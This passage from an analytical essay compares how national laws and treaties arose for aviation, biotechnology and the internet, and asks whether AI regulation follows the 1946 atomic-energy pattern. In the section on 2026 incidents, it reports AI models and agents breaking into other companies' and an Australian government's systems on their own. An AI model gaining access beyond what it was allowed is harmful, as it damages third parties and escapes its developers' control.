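British officials then drafted a law based on their own view, partly "to strengthen the hands of the British delegates" if the talks resumed. Parliament never found time for it. In the spring of 1911, pilots flew over the crowds at the Oxford and Cambridge boat race and at an air show in Hendon, and an aeroplane killed the French war minister in Paris. On 2 June, Parliament passed a much shorter law that let a minister close areas to aircraft to protect the public but did not require pilots to hold licences.

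In February 1913, Parliament granted the power to close British airspace for defence and allowed officers to fire on aircraft that ignored signals to comply. ICAO's history traces the airspace power to the 1911 Act, but the *Draft of a Bill to Amend the Aerial Navigation Act, 1911*, which prints the original Act beside the proposed changes, shows that officials had to ask for it later.

The First World War largely settled the argument over who controlled the air, because governments had seen what foreign aircraft could do. Delegates from twelve countries began work at the Paris peace conference on 17 March 1919, and 27 states signed the Paris Convention on 13 October. The delegates recognised each state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace and agreed on common rules for registering aircraft, certifying that they were fit to fly and licensing their crews. They finished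 in seven months partly because they could build on the 1910 draft, according to ICAO's *The 1919 Paris Convention*. The convention came into force on 11 July 1922.

Britain therefore had a national law eight years before the treaty, but the treaty supplied most of the detailed rules. In December 1920, Parliament replaced the Acts of 1911 and 1913 with a new one to put the treaty into effect. India also had a law from 1911. The sponsors of its replacement, the *Aircraft Act, 1934* (1934), said the old law no longer allowed the government to meet its international obligations.

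The order was different in the United States. American delegates helped draft the Paris Convention, but the United States did not join because of the convention's ties to the League of Nations. States and cities had been regulating aircraft since 1908, but there was still no federal law. *‘Sovereign Skies’ details America’s battle to enact civil aviation policy* (2021), a University of Kansas article about a book by the historian Sean Seyer, describes how a pilot named Herbert Fahy circled low over the dedication of the Lincoln Memorial in May 1922 and drowned out President Harding's speech. Without a federal law, federal officials could do nothing about it. Two weeks later Fahy's plane crashed, killing his passenger.

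Businesses interested in flying asked for federal safety rules, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's history *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes opponents who distrusted government interference or wanted to leave regulation to the states. President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926, more than six and a half years after the international air navigation convention was signed in Paris.

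The U.S. *Air Commerce Act of 1926* required the Secretary of Commerce to register aircraft, rate their airworthiness, examine pilots and write traffic rules, all subjects the Paris Convention had already covered. Congress also claimed "complete sovereignty" over American airspace, in nearly the convention's own words, and let the Secretary admit civil aircraft from countries that admitted American ones.

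In *Regulating a Global Technology within the American Federalist System* (2014), Seyer argues that the convention shaped the Act even though the United States had not joined. He calls this "techno-regulatory peer pressure," in which a government adapts its rules to another's so that people can use a machine on both sides of a border. Officials had already faced this problem with American and Canadian pilots. The similar wording of the convention and the Act supports his argument about the Act's content. The convention probably had less effect on the Act's timing, since the objections that delayed it were about federal power at home.

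In December 1944, 52 states signed the Chicago Convention, which replaced the Paris Convention. The new convention came into force in April 1947 and set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as a permanent agency. By then most countries with airlines had both national laws and treaty obligations, and revised each to fit the other.

### Biotechnology

Biologists restricted their own work before any government did. In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until someone had assessed the danger of a leak.

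In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Participants came from several countries but did not represent their governments, so the first widely accepted rules were international but not set by treaty.

National rules followed within two years. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines for the institutions it supported. Companies that took no federal money could ignore them. Britain set up its Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group later that year, with members from trade unions and the public as well as science. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, acted on its own, suspending the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology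 in July 1976 and passing an ordinance the following winter.

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, several of which would have extended the rules to private laboratories, but none became law. Many biologists lobbied against them, and new experiments suggested that the weakened bacteria used in laboratories were unlikely to survive outside. NIH also already controlled most of the research through its grants, so legislation was less urgent than in 1946, when the Army was waiting for someone to take over its atomic plants.

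The first global treaty on genetically modified organisms, the Cartagena Protocol, followed in January 2000 and came into force in 2003. It dealt with trade rather than laboratory accidents. An exporter generally needs the importing country's consent before first shipping living modified organisms, such as seeds, intended for release into the environment. Governments agreed on these rules about four years after farmers began growing modified crops on a large scale in 1996. The gap of almost 25 years after Asilomar, much like the delay over nuclear weapons, is a misleading measure because there was little to trade before 1996. The United States, a leading exporter of these crops, never joined the protocol.

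The order was reversed for biological weapons, where an international treaty came before national laws. The Biological Weapons Convention, whose members promise not to develop, make or keep such weapons, opened for signature in April 1972, two years before Berg's letter. It came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar, where the organisers had left weapons off the agenda. Members had to enforce the ban at home, and Britain passed a law to do so in 1974. The American law, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, was not enacted until May 1990.

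President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969, however, and this change in American policy helped make the convention possible. American criminal law did not change until long after the convention.

Governments could agree quickly partly because many military planners doubted that biological weapons were useful and because the convention had no inspectors. Without inspections to detect it, the Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Diplomats had spent much of 1946 trying to prevent that kind of cheating with atomic weapons, but they failed to agree on a treaty.

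### The internet

The American government controlled the central functions of the internet for decades without a treaty or a law written for the purpose. The Defense Department paid for the ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet, and government contractors kept the master records that match names to numerical addresses. In 1998 the Commerce Department gave this work to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit in California, but continued to supervise it under contract.

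The last of those contracts expired on 1 October 2016. Officials had controlled the address system because the government had paid for it, much as the government had owned the atomic plants. But they handed it to a private organisation in which companies, technical experts, users and governments take part. Some governments had wanted a United Nations agency to run the system, but no treaty gave one that role.

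National law clearly came first on who is responsible for what people post online. In February 1996 Congress passed a telecommunications law that included section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over their users' posts. No treaty had required this. More than twenty years later, American negotiators put a similar rule into a trade agreement with Canada and Mexico.

Copyright is harder to classify because the order depends on which dates are compared. American officials proposed rules for digital copyright at home in 1995 and promoted similar ones in treaty talks while the legislation stalled in Congress. Governments adopted two treaties on the subject in December 1996, and Congress carried them out in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of October 1998. The American law took effect before the treaties, which did not come into force until 2002.

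Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986, and Britain passed a law against hacking in 1990. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, adopted its Convention on Cybercrime in Budapest in November 2001, and the convention took effect on 1 July 2004. According to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*, members must include a list of crimes in their own laws. The convention therefore followed American and British law but could come before the laws of countries that joined later. It had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

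The United Nations has a cybercrime convention too, but it is not yet in force. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024, according to UNODC, the UN's crime office, and governments began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It will take effect 90 days after the fortieth country joins. By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed but only three had ratified, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The United States had not signed.

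The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, and all attached conditions. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records that Qatar rejected three articles as contrary to Islamic law and its own legislation, and that Vietnam declared that the convention would apply only through Vietnamese law. Russia first proposed the treaty, but its government planned to send it to parliament only by the end of 2026, and with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

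Governments are already discussing additions to the UN Cybercrime Convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that China wants to make it a crime to deliberately spread false information with AI, and that Russia's draft covers extremism and public disorder. Britain, Norway, New Zealand and the European Union first want evidence that existing laws leave a gap. The governments have not agreed on how far outside organisations may take part in the convention's meetings. They are due to consider whether to negotiate a protocol in January 2027.

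### What predicts the order

| Subject | National rule | Treaty | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil flying, Britain | 1911 | 1919 | National law |
| Civil flying, United States | 1926 (federal) | 1919, which the US never joined | Treaty |
| Recombinant DNA research, United States | 1976 | None on laboratory safety; trade protocol in 2000 | National rules |
| Possessing biological weapons, United States | Renounced in 1969; a crime from 1990 | 1972 | National policy, then treaty, then law |
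| Computer crime, United States | 1986 | 2001 | National law |
| Digital copyright, United States | 1998 | Adopted 1996, in force 2002 | Treaty, by date of adoption |

Governments tend to start talks early when people can immediately use a technology across borders. Governments in Europe, where countries are small, met to discuss aircraft less than seven years after the Wright brothers' flight. They did not invite governments from other continents because they thought aircraft from so far away could not realistically operate in Europe. Distance also helped the United States do without a federal aviation law until 1926.

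But a technology that crosses borders does not always lead to an early international agreement. Data travels more easily than aircraft, yet the Budapest Convention came 15 years after the American law on computer crime. Agreement seems to depend more on whether every government gains from having the same rule. A pilot's licence is more useful if other countries accept it, so each government had a reason to adopt the common standard. Governments that promise to help investigate one another's criminals must first agree on what a crime is, and the dispute over extremism in the UN talks shows how difficult that can be.

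When the likely harm is local, local or national authorities usually act first. A falling balloon could ruin a farmer's crop, and many people in Cambridge feared that bacteria might escape from a nearby university laboratory. Neither danger required a treaty, but trade negotiators took up biotechnology once companies were shipping modified seeds abroad.

Ownership seems to have more effect on how a government makes rules than on which level of government acts first. A government that owns or pays for a technology can set conditions through contracts and grants, as American officials did with internet addresses and recombinant DNA. When private owners are involved, their wishes matter a great deal. Aviation businesses asked Congress for regulation because they expected it to make flying safer. Many biologists opposed new laws because they already had rules they could accept.

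The purpose of a rule also affects how early governments agree to it, although "weapons" is too broad a category. Governments banned bombing from balloons in 1899 and biological weapons in 1972, and neither ban provided for inspectors. Nuclear weapons were far more valuable to the great powers, which would not give them up on trust. Governments can therefore agree to weapons treaties very early when they expect to lose little by signing, but early agreement is poor evidence that they will comply.

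### How much a few cases can show

American aviation law is a clear exception, which is enough to disprove the claim that national rules always come first. The six rows in the table cannot show how often they do. Splitting the internet into more subjects, such as privacy or gambling, would change the count without adding another technology.

The selection is also biased towards famous, well-documented technologies. It leaves out technologies that nobody regulated and most of those that governments tried to regulate and then forgot about. Five of the six rows concern the United States, where a federal system and a Senate wary of treaties may have affected whether national rules came first. The cases are not independent, since the 1919 convention reused the 1910 draft and Congress borrowed from both the aviation and copyright treaties.

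The explanations need the most caution, because they come from the same histories they are meant to explain. Anyone who already knows that aviation had an early treaty can find a reason for it in the nature of aircraft. In a fairer test, researchers would make a long list of technologies, decide what counts as a rule and which date to use, and predict whether national rules came first for each technology, all before looking up any of the histories.

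## Whether AI follows the pattern of 1946

AI is a somewhat fairer test than aviation or biotechnology because governments are still writing the rules, so nobody can choose an explanation to fit a known outcome. By 5 December 2026, China, the European Union (EU) and three American states had adopted binding rules for advanced AI models. Governments had also created several international bodies, but none could order a company to do anything. Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

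### Which AI rules came first

Governments agreed on principles for AI before most of them had binding rules on it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a set of principles in May 2019. In June 2020 France, Canada and other governments launched the Global Partnership on AI to bring experts and officials together. The partnership frustrated many of those experts, according to *Going Nuclear?*, a 2023 article by Backovsky and Bryson that draws on Bryson's experience as one of them. The first Trump administration had insisted on terms that ruled out "developing high-level AI norms or policy", and the steering committee took this to bar the experts from studying governance. They had to choose their own problems, and most had little contact with the governments that had nominated them.

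China was the first major power to put binding rules on chatbots. Its internet regulator and six other agencies issued rules on generative AI that took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies must keep their models' output within the government's political limits, and those whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Like the French and Soviet governments in 1945, the Chinese agencies could move quickly because they did not need a legislature's vote.

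The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force on 1 August 2024, 78 years to the day after Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. Its requirements apply in stages, starting in February 2025 with bans on a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The AI Act gave the Commission power to fine these developers from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028.

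American presidents have acted on AI by executive order, which a successor can cancel. In October 2023 Joe Biden required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

State legislatures then passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but a 72-hour deadline for reports. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

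Trump and some members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since an executive order cannot cancel a state law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

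At a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU declared that the most advanced AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Later summits were held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The Seoul summit led to a network of national institutes that test models and compare their methods. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments.

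The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the nearest thing to a binding treaty. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. But it does not cover national defence, and each government may choose how to apply its principles to private companies.

| Step | Atomic energy, counted from Hiroshima | AI, counted from ChatGPT's release |
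|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration that named the danger | 101 days | 336 days (Bletchley) |
| United Nations body | 171 days | Almost 2 years 9 months |
| First binding rules without a legislature's vote | 14 days (Soviet Union) | 258 days (China) |
| First major statute in force | 360 days (United States) | 610 days (EU) |
| General US federal law | 360 days | None after four years |
| Treaty in force that limits who may have the technology | 24 years 7 months | None |

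ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 showed the public what a little-noticed industry could do, much as the White House statement of 6 August 1945 had. The match with Hiroshima is imperfect, because ChatGPT's release was not a disaster.

AI resembles atomic energy in 1946 in one respect, because weak international bodies came first. The United Nations created its atomic commission more than six months before Truman signed the Act, and that commission never controlled a plant. With AI, American law is far behind the international bodies. In both cases governments quickly agreed to talk and several made binding rules at home, but a treaty with real limits took far longer for atomic energy and has not arrived for AI.

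In 1946 the United States had the most advanced atomic programme and passed a law before its partners did. It is also home to the leading AI developers, but China, the EU and US states have made binding rules for them before Congress. The EU's law also blurs the line between national and international rules, because a large enough majority of EU governments can bind the others, whereas no majority at the United Nations could bind the Soviet Union.

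### An industry with private owners

Congress did not have to buy out any companies in 1946. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed for stock market listings in June 2026, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. Owners with that much at stake will probably lobby on every clause of an AI bill, whereas business groups in 1946 had little reason to fight over anything except patents.

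Private owners can also want a law, as aviation businesses did in the 1920s. A developer that faces separate rules in California, New York and Illinois may prefer a single set of federal rules, especially if they are milder. This probably helps explain why both the House draft and a later Senate draft would override state laws. Congress avoided this argument in 1946 because there were no state atomic laws to override.

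The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) uses the atomic laws to argue for central control. It credits the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 with letting private companies develop nuclear power under a single federal regulator, and recommends similarly clear federal rules for AI as the United States competes with China. The 1954 Act is a better model for AI than the 1946 Act because it dealt with companies that owned their reactors. But the essay praises the framework's safety record without mentioning the AEC's conflict between promoting reactors and regulating them, which helped end the agency.

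The same conflict could arise in AI. The federal government's main team of AI testers belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad. A single regulator would give companies clearer rules, but Congress would still have to decide whether that regulator should have a stake in the industry's success.

Congress also has no deadline for acting on AI. In 1946 the Army's wartime money was about to run out, and Groves wanted a successor. AI developers will keep training and selling models even if Congress does nothing in 2027. In this respect an AI law resembles the National Science Foundation, whose creation could wait because other agencies were already paying for research.

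Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September 2026, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The parties have not settled into opposing camps on the issue. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as split between those who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules. The science foundation also had plenty of draft bills and no settled party divide, yet Congress took years to establish it.

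### What the incidents of 2026 did

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, on their own. *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected such attacks to become more common as models with hacking skills spread.

ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) lists similar events that other companies then disclosed. Anthropic said its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, in one case by guessing passwords. Meta said a testing error had let one of its models reach the internet and hack another company. OpenAI also found that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. By the end of September, the company had paused training of its most advanced models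 and delayed the release of one of them.

None of the reported damage came close to the destruction of a city. Critics of the industry blamed poor security at the companies rather than a danger specific to AI, and many of the break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability. Still, the incidents prompted action from senators. On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked the company to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. The same week Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules.

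ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reports that Congress did little about a bipartisan Senate group's 2024 recommendation that the government spend at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards.

In September, Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz were working with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would go further by letting the government block the release of unsafe models. According to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers of the most capable models would have a legal duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators had not published the bill's text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

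If the count begins with the Hugging Face incident, it is too early to say that Congress has been slower on AI than its predecessor was on atomic energy. Rowe's report appeared on 22 July 2026, 136 days before 5 December. McMahon was only introducing his bill on 20 December 1945, 136 days after Hiroshima. To match the speed of 1946, a President would have to sign an AI law by the middle of July 2027. If the count begins with ChatGPT, Congress is already three years behind that pace.

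The 2026 incidents also differ from Hiroshima in that their disclosure made AI developers look careless, whereas the bomb raised its makers' prestige. That may help supporters of regulation, but each disclosure was small enough that the press turned to other stories. A series of minor incidents can keep an issue in public debate without creating the deadline for action that a single disaster does.

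Wimbish and Dayen (2026) rejected the premise that AI needs an emergency response, arguing in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the government could use existing laws. They suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic, which were spending heavily, might slow down more for financial reasons than for safety. Their suspicion is a useful check on companies' stated reasons for a pause, but it does not explain the break-ins, which the companies had no obvious financial reason to disclose.

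American voters seem to care more about AI than Americans in 1945 did about the bomb. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in the November 2026 midterm elections called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In an October 1945 poll, two per cent named the bomb as the country's main problem. The figures are only loosely comparable, because the 1945 pollsters let people name any problem and some voters in 2026 were probably thinking of electricity bills.

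Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027, so Thune will no longer lead the Senate majority. AI became an issue in the contest to replace him. Van Hollen, who challenged Chuck Schumer for the post, complained that the Senate "moves like a glacier" (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). By 23 November, 16 senators publicly supported Schumer and six supported Van Hollen. Schumer's spokesperson also promised comprehensive legislation. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

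Several senators have proposed congressional committees on AI, as Vandenberg and McMahon did for atomic energy. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee in September (Keith, 2026). John Hickenlooper of Colorado suggested something similar in a letter to Schumer and Van Hollen on 19 November (Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen proposed a joint committee of both houses and wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, a group of expert advisers that Congress closed in 1995.

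A joint committee would give a few members time to learn the subject. Having that time helped McMahon's staff write a workable bill. But the rest of Congress might come to depend on what those few members told it, as it did with atomic energy. Public hearings would reduce that dependence. Hickok and Rotenberg fault Schumer for doing much of the Senate's AI work in closed sessions in 2023. McMahon's committee also held private sessions, but it published its general hearings for anyone to read and dispute.

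### Who sets limits on military use

In 1946 Congress argued over whether officers or civilians should control the bomb. The closest parallel in AI is a dispute that began in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude models the armed forces were already using. Anthropic's terms barred using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

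When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

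Both sides could claim to be defending civilian control. Hegseth is a civilian whom the President appointed and the Senate confirmed, and a supplier ordinarily has no say in how the armed forces use a lawful weapon. Those are strong reasons not to let company executives set military policy. But Anthropic was refusing to sell its product for uses it considered unsafe or a threat to civil liberties, which a company may ordinarily do, and was not giving orders to soldiers. The Pentagon could have bought from another company without trying to punish Anthropic for refusing.

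Congress settled a comparable question in 1946 by writing the President's role and the AEC's custody of bombs into law. The two limits on Claude depended on a contract, and another supplier might accept different terms. Congress could turn them into law or reject them openly, and either choice would last longer than a company's policy. The 1946 Act's approach to custody would be harder to apply to AI. The AEC could keep a bomb in a locked building, but a model is a set of files, and a company keeps its own copy after delivering one to the armed forces.

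### Nationalisation and gradual state control

A few writers want to bring back public ownership. In August 2026 Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposed turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandoned them. National laboratories under Congress's supervision would develop the models, and public utilities would run the data centres. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

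The US Constitution requires the government to pay a fair price for property it takes, so taking over two companies with trillion-dollar valuations would be extremely expensive, a problem Congress did not face in 1946. The companies might be cheap after a collapse, but waiting for one would offer no protection while they were succeeding, when they would have the most money to train powerful models. It also would not affect Google, Meta or the Chinese developers.

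Public ownership would not determine how the government used the models either. The AEC built tens of thousands of weapons despite public ownership and civilian control. An agency that ran the leading AI laboratories would face similar pressure to put military work first, and the Pentagon would no longer have to negotiate with an independent supplier.

Others expect the government to take control for security reasons, whether or not the companies fail. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that Washington would bring AI development into a single project like the Manhattan Project. A more cautious version is that the government will gain influence gradually, through purchasing contracts, security requirements, limits on whom companies can sell to, and approval of new models, and will rarely need to own anything.

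Events up to December 2026 fit the cautious version better. Since 2022 the government has restricted exports of advanced chips. Biden required reports on large models, and the Pentagon used its power as a customer against Anthropic. But control has not grown steadily, because Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rule and has since tried to weaken state laws. The Senate draft would let officials block a release, which would resemble the licences that private reactor owners needed after 1954 more than the government monopoly of 1946.

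### Harm that crosses borders

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes health spending statistics. According to ABC News, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal this, although his government found that no personal information had been accessed. The incident was minor, but an American company's product had entered another government's system without anyone taking it across a border.

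An American law could have helped Australia more than an Australian one, because Congress can regulate OpenAI before its models go online. Such a law could require secure testing and prompt warnings to foreign victims. With atomic weapons, by contrast, no American law could make the Soviet Union less dangerous to its neighbors. As long as the leading AI developers are in one country, a law passed quickly there would also protect people elsewhere.

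That protection weakens as similar models spread. Schneier and Sanders put Chinese and open competitors only a few months behind the leading laboratories. Some of these developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run the models. Congress could punish an American who misused one, but it could not recall the files from computers around the world or make a Chinese developer test its next model.

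Klyman and Piliero conclude from this that the nuclear comparison misleads more than it helps. They argue that inspectors can tell a power station from a bomb plant because only bomb-makers need to enrich uranium to a very high level or extract plutonium, while the same AI model might help design a medicine or a nerve agent. They would rather limit what governments do with AI than try to stop its spread. One of their precedents is the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. A similar rule would have given Australia a claim against the United States government as well as a complaint against OpenAI.

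They overstate the difference in one respect. In 1946 the consultants behind the Acheson–Lilienthal report did not trust inspectors to draw the line between safe and dangerous uses. Decades of engineering and agreements helped create the line that inspectors use now, and researchers might likewise develop better ways to separate dangerous uses of AI from safe ones. But nobody has yet found a way that still works after a model's weights are public.

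Supporters of the comparison see chips as AI's equivalent of uranium, a physical input that governments could control. Backovsky and Bryson point out that AI runs on physical machines that need space and energy, and that American export controls on chips already resemble those on nuclear equipment. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviews 43 works, reports that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that controlling them does little once somebody has released a trained model. Chip controls could therefore give governments some control over who trains new frontier models, but would not stop people from copying models already released.

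Several of the works in that review also say that governments lack the agreement about AI's dangers that they had after Hiroshima. This makes 1946 sound more harmonious than it was, since governments agreed that the bomb was terrible but not on who should disarm first. They have not fully agreed even on the danger of AI. Two rivals could still accept narrow rules that benefit both. Klyman and Piliero mention locks that keep nuclear weapons from going off without permission. They say the Americans shared this technology with the Soviet Union because it made both sides safer.

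### What a one-year response is worth

The United States had a monopoly on the bomb, and could set terms alone, for just over four years. Passing the Atomic Energy Act took about a quarter of that time. If Chinese and open models are only a few months behind, the American lead in AI would end before a law that takes a year could pass. Researchers have also doubted that secrecy could lengthen such a lead. The same review cites Toby Ord's argument that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would let the key ideas leak, so rivals would stay close behind.

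Atomic weapons changed slowly while Congress was debating, and the wartime designs did not become obsolete until the tests of 1948. A frontier AI model loses much of its value within months, when a newer one appears. A bill based on the models lawmakers saw in committee could be out of date before the President signed it. Backovsky and Bryson made a similar point about international control in 2023, writing that the world could not wait twelve years for an AI regime, roughly the time it took to set up the International Atomic Energy Agency.

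Legislating faster also has risks. Congress took until 1958 to correct the ban on sharing atomic information with Britain. Lawmakers who hurry an AI bill may lock in the wrong rule, and a mistake would matter more because the facts about AI change every few months.

Legislators can limit this problem by letting officials update the details. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and the Commission can change that number without a new law. California set a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in SB 53 and told a state agency to recommend revisions every year. Both thresholds could still miss a smaller, more efficiently trained model. The Senate draft's power to block a release would not have to depend on a compute threshold, but officials would need enough staff and access to test each model before its developer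 finished the next one.
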